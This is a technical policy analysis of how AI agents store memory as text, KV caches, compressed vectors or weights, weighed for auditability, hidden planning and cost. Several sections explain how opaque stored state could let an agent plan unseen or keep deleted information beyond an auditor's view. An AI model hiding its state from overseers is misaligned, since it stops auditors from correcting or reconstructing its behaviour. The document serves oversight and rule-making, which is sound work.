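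The claim that caches barely add depth has an exception among looped transformers, newer models that run the same layers several times for each token. MBaert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, considers a model with ten loops and room for only five sets of keys and values. The sixth loop overwrites what the first loop stored. The next token's first loop can then read the result of the previous token's sixth, so the chain of computation gets longer with every token even though no token gets more than ten loops. Sheffield and colleagues agree that depth in such a design grows in proportion to the number of tokens, yet a rule that exempts KV caches by name would exempt this one too.

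A high depth score can also be a false alarm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scores far higher than similar models because each layer repeatedly rescales a table of just 16 numbers. These calculations add about 12,200 to its depth but use no learned parameters, so they can't contain hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition of depth.

The loop's speed also matters. If the payroll agent saved a final hidden state once a week and loaded it the next, its opaque chain would grow by 36 layers a week. A model that reasoned in vectors could match a year of this growth in 52 steps of a single reply. Redwood counts slow loops toward depth but finds them less worrying, and discusses a variant that would exempt loops that run once a day or once a week. That exemption would be reasonable in a rule about hidden planning, but it would defeat a rule about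 memory, which is mainly meant to cover stored state like the payroll agent's.

### Sorting the stored state

For memory, then, the drafter has to consider depth and also ask whether a person can still read all the source text that went into the stored state, and whether someone could rebuild the state from that text. The table applies both tests to the kinds of state an agent is likely to keep.

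| Stored state | What a person can read | Effect on opaque depth | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, code and JSON | All of it | None | Allow |
| Embedding index that points to text | Every record, though not why the search ranked it first | None | Allow, and log which records the agent received |
| Prefix cache with the source text kept | The whole source | Almost none in an ordinary transformer | Allow |
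| Pruned or compressed cache | The source, if archived, but not what survived | Small for pruning; more if a trained network rewrites the cache repeatedly | Treat as memory, not as a cache |
| Trained memory vectors | The source, if one exists and someone archived it | Large if new vectors build on old ones | Forbid, or allow only with conditions |
| Images of text | All of it at full size | None, unless training optimises the images themselves | Allow if a legible original survives |
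| Encrypted summary | Nothing for the customer; possibly everything for the provider | Impossible to tell from outside | Make the provider disclose the format and decrypt for auditors |
| Weight updates | The training data, if kept | None between runs; potentially large during a run | Cover with a separate rule on training records |

A prefix cache and a pruned cache are easy to confuse because both are KV caches and both can sit beside a readable transcript. *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Penaloza, Malenfant and colleagues, 2026) shows why the difference matters. When a transcript gets too long, the usual approach is to delete some of the text and recompute the cache from what remains. KV-streams instead deletes the cache entries for the old text and keeps the other entries unchanged, which avoids recomputing them. But the model computed those entries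 while it still had access to the old text, so they may carry information from it. Recomputing them from the remaining text would give different numbers. In a controlled test, reinforcement learning alone taught a model to use the retained entries to carry information forward from deleted text.

Suppose the payroll agent reads a list of salaries on Monday morning and the harness removes it from the transcript that afternoon. On Tuesday a developer opens the agent's context and finds no salaries, but the list can still influence the agent through the surviving entries. To outlast each further deletion, the information has to move into entries at least one layer higher, so in a 36-layer model it must disappear or turn into text after a few dozen rounds. Depth therefore stays low, and a depth limit would never detect the problem.

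An auditor could reproduce the effect of pruning a cache, but only from an archive that holds the complete transcript and a record of when each part was deleted. Penaloza and colleagues' training software does this in one pass by hiding each deleted stretch of the full transcript from the tokens that came after its deletion. For a pruned cache, "source text" therefore has to mean both the transcript and the deletion record.

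Compression goes further than pruning. *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents* (2026) separates methods that drop tokens from methods that replace them with learned or optimised states. When tokens are only dropped, an auditor can at least list those that remain. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) uses the second kind, fitting new keys and values to imitate the full cache's behaviour, and suggests it for long-running coding agents, either instead of written summaries or alongside them. In *Still*, O'Neill (2026) trains a small network for each layer that writes the new entries in a single pass, compressing the cache by a factor of 8 to 200. At the top of that range, a 10,000-token transcript would become fifty entries per layer, none of which would correspond to a particular word. Still can also be applied repeatedly during a long task, and each round would add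 the small network's computation to the opaque chain. Such caches are more like Thursday's vectors than like a prefix cache.

Drafters also can't assume that anything called a cache will expire within the hour. *BIO-MEMART* (2026) builds on MemArt, a system that uses stored blocks of KV cache as an agent's long-term memory. It deals with a pool of blocks shared by several people, where the system has to decide whose history each user may reach. A rule should therefore depend on what a cache is for and where it came from.

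Some agents now store their history as images of text, because a model can often read a page as an image using fewer tokens than the words would take. In *Resolution as Attention for Efficient Agent Memory Perception* (2026), the system keeps a full-size image of every past interaction and shows the agent a smaller copy when the interaction seems less relevant. At half the width and height, a page takes about a quarter as many tokens. An auditor can read the originals, but needs to know the scale to tell whether the agent could read its copy. *ScrapMem* (2026) instead lowers the resolution and image quality of the stored pages themselves as they age, so the record gradually becomes harder to read for both the auditor and the agent. *AgentOCR* (2026), which stores an agent's past observations and actions as images, notes that poor rendering settings may make the text harder to read from the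 start. Keeping one legible copy solves all three problems, and storage is cheap compared with tokens.

The providers' documentation does little to show which row of the table an encrypted summary belongs in. OpenAI says the item its servers return after compaction holds "key prior state and reasoning" and is "not intended to be human-interpretable". The same page also refers to the model producing a "summary", which suggests the item contains text but doesn't confirm it. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a similar encrypted item, which developers must pass back unmodified. OpenAI tells developers they can drop everything before the latest compaction item to keep requests small. If the payroll company does this without first saving the old messages, it loses the only copy it could read.

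Weight updates are the clearest example of how depth and readability differ. Sheffield and colleagues exclude training between runs from depth because they regard it as something the company does to the model, not as part of the model's reasoning. They count training during a run because the weights then carry opaque state from one step to the next. But deleting one employee's details from the payroll agent is equally hard in both cases.

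*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, treats memory as one of five sources of evidence about what AI systems are doing. In a summary of the report, Taylor writes that current systems store their memories in text, but future ones might use vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions. The report recommends that developers preserve text-based memory where possible and keep logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. A rule could require either of these safeguards without the other.

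### Three possible rules

A *text-only* rule would require anything an agent carries from one session to the next to be words, code, structured data or legible images. It is the easiest rule to understand and check, since an inspector can open the files. It needs an exemption for caches, which could be limited to those the operator can discard at any time and rebuild from the text the agent can currently see. This would exempt prefix caches but not the cache in KV-streams. The exemption should also exclude designs in which early layers can read what later layers stored.

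This rule would allow notes that are false, incomplete or written in a private shorthand. It would also block some fairly harmless designs, such as fifty vectors stored beside a complete transcript of the week. And it would not cover weight updates unless it explicitly included them.

A *source-text* rule would allow any format as long as the operator keeps the full readable source where the agent can't alter it. Pruned caches, compressed caches and trained vectors would become legal, but vectors with no written source would remain forbidden. After an incident, an investigator could find out everything the agent might have known, but not which parts it had retained.

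On its own, the source-text rule does little about unseen planning. In the worked example, the harness could archive every word of all 50 steps while the hidden state still passed from each step to the next, forming a chain of 1,800 layers. The archive would record only what went into the computation. Requiring the operator to compute every stored vector directly from text, never from an earlier vector, would close most of this gap. Saving one final hidden state and using it once would then give a chain of about 72 layers, 36 to make the vector and 36 to use it, and the chain could not grow from week to week. The payroll agent could compress the whole transcript each Thursday but could not update last Thursday's vectors, so it would need more computation as the archive grew.

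The archive also creates a privacy problem because it keeps whatever the agent has seen, including material that someone may later ask the company to erase. Deleting that material would mean deleting the source text and every vector computed from it, so the operator would need to track which vectors came from which text.

A *disclosure-only* rule would permit everything in the table and require developers to say what they use. Redwood Research proposes a voluntary version in which AI companies would report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models and, ideally, say whether their agents communicate in vectors, store shared memories in vectors or receive parts of one another's KV caches. The reports would cover internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outside evaluators would verify the reports, possibly without seeing the architecture,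 by interviewing staff and giving them a whistleblowing channel. Each company would also publish its policy on trading monitorability against performance.

Disclosure makes sense while nobody is sure how useful or harmful latent memory is, and it would give future legislators facts that are now mostly secret. It would not help the payroll company's auditor, who still could not read the agent's memory.

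The choice depends on what the rule is for. A regulator that needs to reconstruct incidents can accept the source-text rule, and one that also fears hidden planning can add the ban on building vectors from vectors. The developer who found the wrong function named in the progress file needs to correct what the agent believes by changing one line. An archive doesn't allow that, so this part of the agent's memory must itself be text, whatever format the rest is in.

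## Calculating the compute and latency cost

Text takes up almost no space, but a model has to process it again whenever its KV cache is gone. Keeping the cache avoids that work, but the cache can be tens of thousands of times larger than the text. An operator can estimate the storage and processing involved from a few published numbers, then calculate what a readability rule would add to its bill.

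### The size of a cache

A transformer layer runs attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. Most current models let several query heads share one set of keys and values, so the size of the cache depends on the number of key-value heads:

$$\text{cache size in bytes}=2\times L\times H\times d_h\times b\times n$$

Here *L* is the number of layers, *H* the number of key-value heads, *d_h* the length of each head's vectors, *b* the number of bytes per number and *n* the number of tokens. The factor of 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value.

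The configuration file for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, lists 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, vectors of 128 numbers and a 16-bit format, which takes two bytes per number. Each head stores one key vector and one value vector per token in every layer, so each token adds 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2, or 147,456 bytes, to the key-value cache.

Suppose the payroll agent has built up a memory of 30,000 tokens, or about 22,500 words. Its cache takes up 4.4 GB, about 37,000 times as much as the same memory stored as plain text, which takes up about 120 KB. Deleting the text would therefore save a company almost no disk space. Even Thursday's fifty vectors are bigger than the text, at about 410 KB, because each contains 4,096 numbers, the width of Qwen3-8B's hidden states.

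### The work of reading

When the model has no cache to load, it has to run prefill on the whole memory. The number of arithmetic operations is roughly

$$\text{prefill}\approx 2Pn+2L\,d_a\,n^2$$

where *P* is the number of parameters that process each token and *d_a* is the combined width of the query heads. The first term counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token. The second is the cost of attention, which grows with the square of the length because every token looks back at all the tokens before it.

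Qwen3-8B has 6.95 billion parameters without its embedding tables, according to Qwen, and its 32 query heads have a combined width of 4,096. For 30,000 tokens, the first term is 417 trillion operations and the second is 265 trillion, for a total of 682 trillion. A data-centre GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, an assumed but realistic rate, would take 1.7 seconds. The two terms are equal at about 47,000 tokens, and doubling a memory of that length would triple the number of operations.

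Loading a cache removes most of this but not all of it. If *m* new tokens follow a cached memory of *n* tokens, the model still has to process the new ones, and each of them still looks back at the whole memory:

$$\text{work with a cache}\approx 2Pm+4L\,d_a\,m\left(n+\tfrac{m}{2}\right)$$

Processing a new tool result of 500 tokens takes about 7 trillion operations for the parameters and 9 trillion for attention. The agent would need only the 7 trillion if it had almost no memory, so a long memory more than doubles the work per new token even when the cache never fails.

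### What providers charge for cached text

Companies that use a hosted model pay per token, and providers charge much less for cached input. The prices in the table come from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Google and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*.

| Model | Input per million tokens, uncached / cached | Reading 30,000 tokens, uncached / cached | Charge for creating or keeping the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
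| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 / $0.20 | $0.24 / $0.006 | $10 per million tokens for five minutes, $16 for an hour |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 / $0.40 | $0.24 / $0.012 | $10 per million tokens for 30 minutes, $20 for 12 hours |
| Gemini, third-generation Pro | $2.00 / $0.20 | $0.06 / $0.006 | $4.50 per million tokens per hour |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, off-peak | $0.66 / $0.022 | $0.02 / $0.0007 | None listed |

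Anthropic and OpenAI charge a write price instead of the ordinary input price for tokens written to the cache. On Claude Fable 5.2, caching 30,000 tokens for five minutes costs $0.30 instead of $0.24, so caching saves money once the agent uses the memory a second time.

Google charges by the hour to store a cache, and storing the payroll agent's memory on the Pro model costs about $0.135 an hour. Each cached read saves $0.054, so storage saves money only if the agent reads the memory at least three times an hour. Keeping the cache for a full week would cost about $22.70, while processing the text again the following Monday would cost six cents.

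Cached input has become cheaper relative to uncached input with recent models. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* (2025) reports savings of up to 90% of cost and 85% of latency. Most of the company's older models still have a tenfold discount on cached input, while Fable 5.2 has a fortyfold discount. OpenAI's discount rose from tenfold on GPT-6 Astra to twentyfold on GPT-6.2 Astra. Providers may set these prices to win customers, so the formulas are a better guide for a company running its own hardware. But for anyone who buys access to a model, older estimates of the cost of readable memory are probably too high.

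### Four designs for the same memory

Suppose the harness puts a different 500-token tool result after the 30,000-token memory at each step. It could process the full text every time or keep the memory's cache. It could also replace the memory with a 1,000-token summary, or turn the memory into fifty vectors and delete the text. The table compares these four designs once they are running. The work and time are for Qwen3-8B at 400 trillion operations a second, and the cost applies Fable 5.2's prices to the same token counts. Time to first token is the wait before the model starts its reply.

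| Design | Storage | Prefill per step (operations) | Time to first token | Input cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading all the text | 120 KB | 698 trillion | 1.7 seconds | $0.244 |
| Text with prefix caching | 120 KB, plus a 4.4 GB cache | 16 trillion | 0.04 seconds | $0.010 |
| Short text summary | 4 KB, plus a 0.15 GB cache | 7.3 trillion | 0.02 seconds | $0.004 |
| Fifty vectors, text deleted | 0.4 MB, plus a 7 MB cache | 7.0 trillion | 0.02 seconds | $0.004 |

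None of the four providers lists a price for memory vectors, so the last row uses the price of fifty cached tokens as an estimate for fifty vectors. The times are lower limits because they leave out queueing and other overheads.

These figures also apply only if the cache is already in the GPU's memory. Copying 4.4 GB from the server's main memory at 50 GB a second adds 0.09 seconds, and reading it from a disk at 5 GB a second adds 0.9 seconds. Over a 10-gigabit network, the transfer takes 3.5 seconds, twice as long as recomputing the cache from the text. A company with slow storage may therefore be better off keeping only the text.

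Over 50 steps, input costs $12.20 if the agent re-reads everything and about $0.79 with prefix caching, including the first write to the cache. Replies cost the same under every design. A 500-token reply from Fable 5.2 costs $0.02, which is more than the input costs per step under any design except re-reading.

If the cache is still warm, making the summary costs $0.006 to read the memory and $0.04 to write 1,000 tokens. The summary then saves just under $0.006 a step compared with cached full text, so it pays for itself after eight steps, or after 48 if the cache has expired. The vectors have a similar one-time cost, because a compressor has to read all 30,000 tokens, and someone has to train the compressor first.

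Cost per step can also be misleading if cheaper memory makes the agent take more steps. Yang and colleagues include retries in their formula for an agent's total cost, along with generated tokens, tools and memory. They warn that an overly compressed memory may leave out information the agent needs. Suppose the summary or the vectors omit that locking the payments table did not help, and the agent spends ten steps trying it again. At about $0.024 a step including replies, those steps cost about $0.24, as much as the smaller memory saves in 40 steps.

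### When prefix caching fails

If the developer edits the first line of a 30,000-token memory, processing the memory in the next step on Fable 5.2 costs $0.30 instead of $0.006. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has no separate cache for each file that could reduce this cost. Changing the last line costs almost nothing, so a harness should put stable material first and frequently changed notes last.

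Some cache misses come from careless prompt design. Anthropic describes a harness that puts a timestamp inside the part of the prompt it marks for caching, so every request is billed at the higher write price and none at the lower read price. Other misses happen during normal use. On most Claude models, changing the model's reasoning effort forces Claude Code to reprocess the whole conversation. Dropping old screenshots to stay under a size limit forces it to reprocess everything from the earliest removed screenshot onward.

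Caching can also delay corrections. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, a project's file of standing instructions, when a session starts. If the developer edits the main file during the session, the agent keeps using the old version, and so keeps the cache, until someone restarts, clears or compacts the session. For ordinary files, the harness can append a notice that the file has changed. This takes little compute and keeps the cache, and it would work for the developer who wants to correct a wrong function name. It would not satisfy an employee who wants personal details removed, because the old text stays in the prompt. If that text is removed, the model has to process everything after it again.

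The cache may also expire. Anthropic measures the five-minute lifetime from the start of the request, so if the model spends four minutes writing a reply, the next request has to begin within about a minute. Each use restarts the five minutes for free. If the developer often takes half-hour breaks, a one-hour write for $0.48 is cheaper than two five-minute writes for $0.60 in total.

A new model version makes every old cache useless, since the keys and values depend on the model's weights. If the memory is stored as text, rebuilding the cache takes one extra prefill. Fifty vectors made for the old model are a bigger problem, because the new model wasn't trained to use them and nobody can make new ones without the source text. The company would have to keep running the old model, find a way to translate the vectors or give up the memory.

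### Reusing caches in a different order

Agents that search their memory often run into this problem. The payroll agent might retrieve three incident reports, and an hour later retrieve two of them in a different order. The prefix changes even though the text of those two reports is the same.

Looking up a tenth of an agent's memory at each step can cost more than keeping all of it in a stable prompt, provided it all fits. On Fable 5.2, 3,000 tokens of freshly retrieved text cost $0.024 uncached, four times as much as reading the whole 30,000-token memory from a warm cache.

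Researchers have tried to solve this with *position-independent caching*, which computes a separate cache for each report and joins the caches as needed. The joined cache differs from a normal one because the model processed each report without seeing the others, and at a different position in the prompt. *ATTUNER* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. On tasks with a single stored item, directly reusing its cache cut the time to first token by a factor of 1.29 to 3.91. Accuracy stayed within 1.45 points of normal prefill on a logic test and a medical-calculation test, but on a set of theorem problems it fell by 4.42 points for the smaller model and 7.90 for the larger.

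Joining caches did more damage when the answer depended on several items. On MuSiQue, a test whose questions require facts from more than one document, Qwen3-4B gave exactly the right answer 47.79% of the time with normal prefill and 34.84% with joined caches. Correcting the positions made little difference. Chen and colleagues then kept the stored values but replaced the attention weights with those from a normal run, and the score rose to 47.91%. The stored values were still good, but the model was attending to the wrong tokens.

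That experiment needs a normal run to copy from, so it saves nothing in practice. ATTUNER gets a similar result by training an adjustment to the model's queries that amounts to less than 0.05% of the model's parameters. It doesn't change the stored caches, matches the quality of normal prefill and is up to 3.73 times as fast.

Other methods repair the cache instead. CacheBlend recomputes the tokens whose keys and values have changed most, but *AgentKVShift* (Pandey, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found that it works badly on agent memories, which often contain summaries and tags as well as raw text. The paper tested CacheBlend on questions about long conversations, scoring answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones. With a note-based memory, Qwen3-4B scored 0.444 when it processed all the text and 0.360 when CacheBlend recomputed a tenth of it.

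Pandey and colleagues noticed that most of the error within a memory was a single shift affecting all its tokens. AgentKVShift therefore recomputes a sample of tokens, averages the difference between their new and old keys, and adds that average to the others:

$$k_j^{\text{new}}=k_j^{\text{old}}+w_j\,\hat{\mu}$$

Here *μ̂* is the average difference, and the weight *w_j* is larger for tokens whose keys have changed more in the first layer. The method treats values the same way. It raised the score to 0.429 and made prefill 2 to 3.5 times as fast as processing everything. Pandey and colleagues report a remaining loss of 1.5% to 6%, although their results for Mistral-7B with the same kind of memory show a loss of about 7.5%.

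In *You Need an Encoder for Native Position-Independent Caching*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe COMB, a system built around a trained encoder. COMB cuts the time to first token by 51% to 94% with comparable accuracy. DARIC (2026) uses measured patterns of error to select which tokens to recompute, and is 1.1 to 4.5 times as fast as earlier methods with negligible loss of quality. Both are designed to work with existing serving software. A company that runs an open-weight model could adopt methods like these, but one that buys access to Claude can't change how Anthropic caches its prompts.

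These methods start from text and keep it, so none of them makes memory less readable. They also show that the low figures in the table's second row depend on a stable prompt. If an agent's memory changes order at every step, its compute and latency will fall between those of using cached text and those of re-reading all of it.

### Waiting for a memory search

The harness has to find a memory before the model can process it, and Khan and Lipizzi argue in *Memory in the Loop* (2026) that the speed of this search can change what an agent does. A store running inside the agent's own program returns a result in about 100 microseconds, while a cloud database takes about 110 milliseconds. An agent that makes 20 lookups in a turn waits a total of 1.7 milliseconds with the in-program store or 2.2 seconds with the cloud database.

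In one experiment, an agent received 24 security alerts over four turns. Half were reworded duplicates, and the agent could see only its last four exchanges, so it needed the memory store to check whether it had already investigated an alert. Lookups were limited to 100 milliseconds per turn, after which the agent investigated alerts without checking. With the fast store, it repeated none of the 12 duplicate investigations. With an extra 15 milliseconds per lookup, it repeated about 1.5 on average. With an extra 110 milliseconds, no lookup could finish within the limit, and it repeated an average of 7.2.

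The store gave correct answers at every speed, so the harm came entirely from checks the agent skipped. The harm also depended on the time limit, which Khan and Lipizzi set slightly shorter than one cloud lookup. If an operator let the agent wait for the lookup, the agent would be slower but would not necessarily forget more.

They also give a formula for the number of lookups an agent can afford per step. If memory may take up a share *β* of the total time, the model reasons for *r* seconds per step and each lookup takes *c* seconds, then

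$$f_{\max}=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{r}{c}$$

If memory gets a 10% share of the time and reasoning takes one second, an agent with a local store and a local embedding model has time for about 950 lookups per step. If it has to send each query to an outside embedding service, it has time for only about half a lookup, even with a local store. Embedding over a network takes 200 to 400 milliseconds, which is longer than the cloud database takes to do a lookup.

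None of this delay comes from storing memory as text. A file of vectors in a distant database would take just as long to reach, and a local text store is fast enough to consult at every step. Cost also depends on how the agent keeps its text memory. Khan and Lipizzi compared an agent that restated all its important facts in every reply with one that saved them to a store and looked them up when needed. After 25 turns, the restating agent had cost 1.23 to 1.58 times as much as one with no memory aid, depending on the model, while the agent with a store had cost 1.00 to 1.26 times as much. Restating is expensive because it uses output tokens, which on Fable 5.2 cost five times as much as uncached input tokens and 200 times as much as cached ones.

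### The gap that matters

Papers on latent memory often compare it with an agent that re-reads all its text. In the worked example, vectors are $0.24 a step cheaper than re-reading. But a company that had to keep its memory in text would use a cache, which would cut the gap to about $0.006, so the comparison with re-reading overstates the cost of the rule fortyfold. Once replies are included, a step costs about $0.030 with cached text and $0.024 with vectors, so the rule would add about a quarter to the payroll agent's model bill.

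For a company with its own hardware, GPU memory is the more serious concern. Qwen3-8B's weights take about 16 GB, so an 80 GB GPU has room for about 14 agents with 4.4 GB caches. It could hold thousands of agents with fifty vectors each, though other limits would apply well before that. Long caches also slow down text generation, because the GPU must read the model's weights and every agent's cache for each new token. With ten agents running at once, it reads about 61 GB per token with full caches and 16 GB with vectors.

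The gap widens as the memory grows. At a million tokens, a cached read on Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 a step, or $200 over a thousand steps. If Qwen3-8B could accept that much text, its cache would be 147 GB, and attending to the memory would take over 40 times as much compute per new token as the rest of the model. Newer models reduce these demands with more efficient forms of attention, but long prompts still cost more to serve. Google doubles the input price of its Pro model for prompts above 200,000 tokens and raises the output price from $12 to $18 per million tokens.

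The size of the gap also depends on the rule. Under a source-text rule, archiving the text beside the fifty vectors would add 120 KB of storage but almost no compute, because the model would do no extra work. A text-only rule would require either a summary or the full text with a cache.

Processing the summary takes almost exactly as much compute as processing the vectors at every step. Saving compute is therefore a reason to choose latent memory over a full transcript, but a poor reason to choose it over a short written summary. Fifty vectors are worth using instead of a 1,000-token summary only if they preserve useful information that the summary would lose.

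## Judging claims that latent memory works better than text

The usual argument for latent memory is that vectors preserve more information than text does. If they do, a rule requiring readable memory makes agents less capable, and whoever writes the rule has to weigh that loss against the benefits of oversight.

The claim that latent memory works better than text rests on a theoretical argument about bandwidth and on experiments with small models. Some of the experiments compress an agent's own history into vectors. Others test latent handoff, in which one agent passes another vectors or a KV cache instead of a written message.

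### The bandwidth argument

When a model writes, it reduces each hidden state to one token from a fixed vocabulary. A choice among |*V*| tokens can carry at most log₂|*V*| bits. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of latent communication, puts this limit at 15 to 17 bits and the raw capacity of a hidden state at more than 40,000. In Qwen3-8B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits.

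The lost bits could matter. Suppose that on Tuesday the payroll agent is considering three possible causes of the bug: the scheduler (most likely), the database lock (plausible) and a time-zone setting (unlikely). Its hidden state can reflect all three and their relative probabilities. If it writes only "the scheduler is probably at fault" in its note, it starts Wednesday with just one of them.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, build a general argument on this kind of loss. They treat writing as a function that maps many different hidden states to the same sentence. An agent that reads the sentence can only estimate the state behind it, and the errors add up over *T* exchanges:

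$$L_{\text{cascade}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{j}\left[\lVert h_t^{(j)}-\hat h_t^{(j)}\rVert^2\right]$$

Here *h* is the state of agent *j*, *ĥ* is the estimate recovered from its message, and the average runs over the agents. Zhou and colleagues argue that better prompts cannot bring this total to zero, and they link it to agents that drift from their goals or confuse their roles. They want future models to exchange structured vectors and keep language as a way for people to inspect and debug them. Their position paper reports no experiments of its own.

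*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) compares the capacity of *n* tokens with that of *m* vectors:

$$C_{\text{text}}=n\log_2|V|,\qquad C_{\text{latent}}=m\,d_{\text{eff}}\log_2 B$$

In the second formula, *d*ₑff is the number of entries in each vector that can vary independently, and *B* is the number of distinguishable values each entry can take. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a vector can carry more information than a token once it has 18 such entries with two values each. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, that is a small fraction of the entries.

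This shows that one vector can hold more than one token, but an agent isn't limited to writing one token. *StateBridge* (2026) calculates that a 64-token message carries at most about 1,101 bits. By the same arithmetic, a 1,000-token summary carries up to about 17,200. The payroll agent's note was incomplete because it was short, and another thirty words on the database lock and the time-zone setting would have fixed that.

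The capacity formula also assumes that every combination of values can occur and that the model can tell them apart. A thermometer that displays ten decimal places is no more informative than one that displays two if the other eight are noise. The error total in Zhou and colleagues' argument has a related weakness. It measures the distance between hidden states, but the agent on Wednesday needs to know what to check next, and it can know that without recreating Tuesday's hidden state.

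Vectors also cannot hold more information about a week's work than the transcript they came from. The payroll agent's 30,000-token memory contains at most about 516,000 bits. Fifty vectors have a raw capacity of about 3.3 million bits, but computing them from the transcript cannot add facts about the payroll system that the transcript lacks. The bit count is therefore an argument against short summaries, but it gives no reason to prefer vectors to the full text.

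Vectors can add conclusions that a model has already drawn from the transcript. A model that reads only the transcript has to infer again that the payment job runs twice when the clocks go back, while a vector might already encode that conclusion. Only experiments can show whether the vector does encode it and whether the next model can use it.

### Compressing an agent's history

Early methods worked on prompts. In 2023, the gist tokens method condensed an instruction into a few trained tokens, and autoencoder methods trained a model to turn a passage into vectors that it could use to reconstruct the passage. Later work moved to longer material, such as Cartridges (2025), which trains a small reusable cache for a long document in advance.

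ElasticMem, which Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) present in *ElasticMem*, applies the idea to an agent's long-term memory. It works in four steps:

1. A frozen model reads each chunk of past text once. The system stores the hidden state of the chunk's last token as a search key and the last several hidden states as its content.
2. When a question arrives, the agent's own hidden state serves as the search query.
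3. A small network decides how many vectors each retrieved chunk should contribute, from none up to a fixed maximum.
4. A trained projector converts those vectors into a form the model can accept as input, and the model answers.

Feng and colleagues trained ElasticMem by rewarding correct answers and actions. They tested it with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on four sets of questions about long conversations and personal histories, and on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out chores through text commands. ElasticMem's accuracy on the questions was 26.2% higher than the strongest competitor's with the smaller model and 24.6% higher with the larger. Its success rate on ALFWorld was 66.3% higher with the smaller model and 27.2% higher with the larger.

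These are relative gains, which look large when the starting point is low. A rise from 12% to 20%, for example, is a 67% gain. With the 3-billion-parameter model, one of the text systems, MemoryBank, averaged 37% on the questions and succeeded in only 8% of ALFWorld tasks.

Training also added a small set of weights to the model that answers the questions. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on the task, which a text agent could also receive. Feng and colleagues' controlled comparisons of the training objective and the number of trained parameters are more direct evidence on the choice of format than the headline figures.

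In its vectors, ElasticMem keeps only the last several hidden states of each chunk, so an employee number near the start survives there only if the model carried it into those states. That may be good enough for remembering that a user prefers short answers, but it's risky for the payroll agent, which needs account numbers to be right to the last digit. ElasticMem also keeps the text of every chunk beside the vectors, so it could comply with a source-text rule, but not with a text-only rule.

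The compressor in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* turns each tool output, such as a long log file, into a few vectors as it arrives. It is trained so that a version of the agent that sees only the vectors chooses the same next action as a version that sees the full output. This target suits the next action, but it does little to preserve details that become important only later, such as a line in Tuesday's log that the agent needs on Friday.

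### Passing caches between agents

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, the best-known latent handoff system. In one version, four copies of the same model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. In the text baseline, each agent writes out its reasoning for the next one to read. In LatentMAS, only the solver writes text. The planner reads the question and then feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. A fixed matrix, calculated from the model's existing weights, converts each hidden state into an input the first layer can accept. The planner repeats this up to 80 times, then passes its whole KV cache to the critic.

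This design needs no training, but it feeds hidden states back into the bottom layer, forming the kind of long, opaque chain that worries people who want to limit unseen planning.

Zou and colleagues calculate that a latent step in Qwen3-8B can be 377 times as efficient as a text token. That figure matches the result of assuming that each of the 4,096 entries in a hidden state has three distinguishable values. The measured advantage over the text team was much smaller, at about four times the speed and 2.8% higher accuracy on average. In another version, where specialist agents report to a summariser, the advantage was 4.3 times the speed and 4.6% higher accuracy.

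The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B with four agents in sequence, with the time each run took in brackets.

| Test | One agent | Four agents using text | Four agents using LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 81.1% (449 s) | 92.3% (1,739 s) | 93.8% (543 s) |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 91.0% (266 s) | 94.6% (2,059 s) | 94.4% (703 s) |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 53.0% (476 s) | 75.0% (1,923 s) | 75.3% (928 s) |
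| MBPP+ (short programs) | 64.8% (1,064 s) | 69.5% (3,628 s) | 74.6% (1,275 s) |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 74.4% (502 s) | 80.5% (1,619 s) | 80.5% (497 s) |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 50.0% (421 s) | 53.3% (2,808 s) | 56.7% (688 s) |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 39.9% (813 s) | 43.4% (5,771 s) | 45.5% (854 s) |

Most of the improvement came from using several agents, and agents that communicate in text already get that benefit. On MedQA, a team communicating in text scored 22 points more than a single agent, and switching from text to caches added another 0.3. The clearest exception is MBPP+, where caches added 5.1 points. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 3.4-point gain there amounts to one more correct answer.

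The speed gain is much more consistent. LatentMAS was faster than the text team on every test in the table, and it was still 2.6 to 7 times as fast when Zou and colleagues ran the text team on vLLM, software built for serving models efficiently. But LatentMAS was slower than a single agent on six of the seven tests.

*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for connecting two different models that read the same question. A trained network called a fuser translates the first model's cache into the second's format and adds it to the second's own cache, and a gate at each layer controls whether the addition is included. In the main tests, the second model was Qwen3-0.6B, which is tiny by current standards. It was paired with three other small models in turn, and averaged 3.1 to 5.4 points higher on four multiple-choice tests with the fuser than with a written message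 from the first model.

Cache-to-Cache was also about 2.5 times as fast as text exchange on average. In one timing test, the text exchange took 1.6 seconds, including the 1.3 seconds the first model spent writing an 80-token message. The cache exchange took less than half a second.

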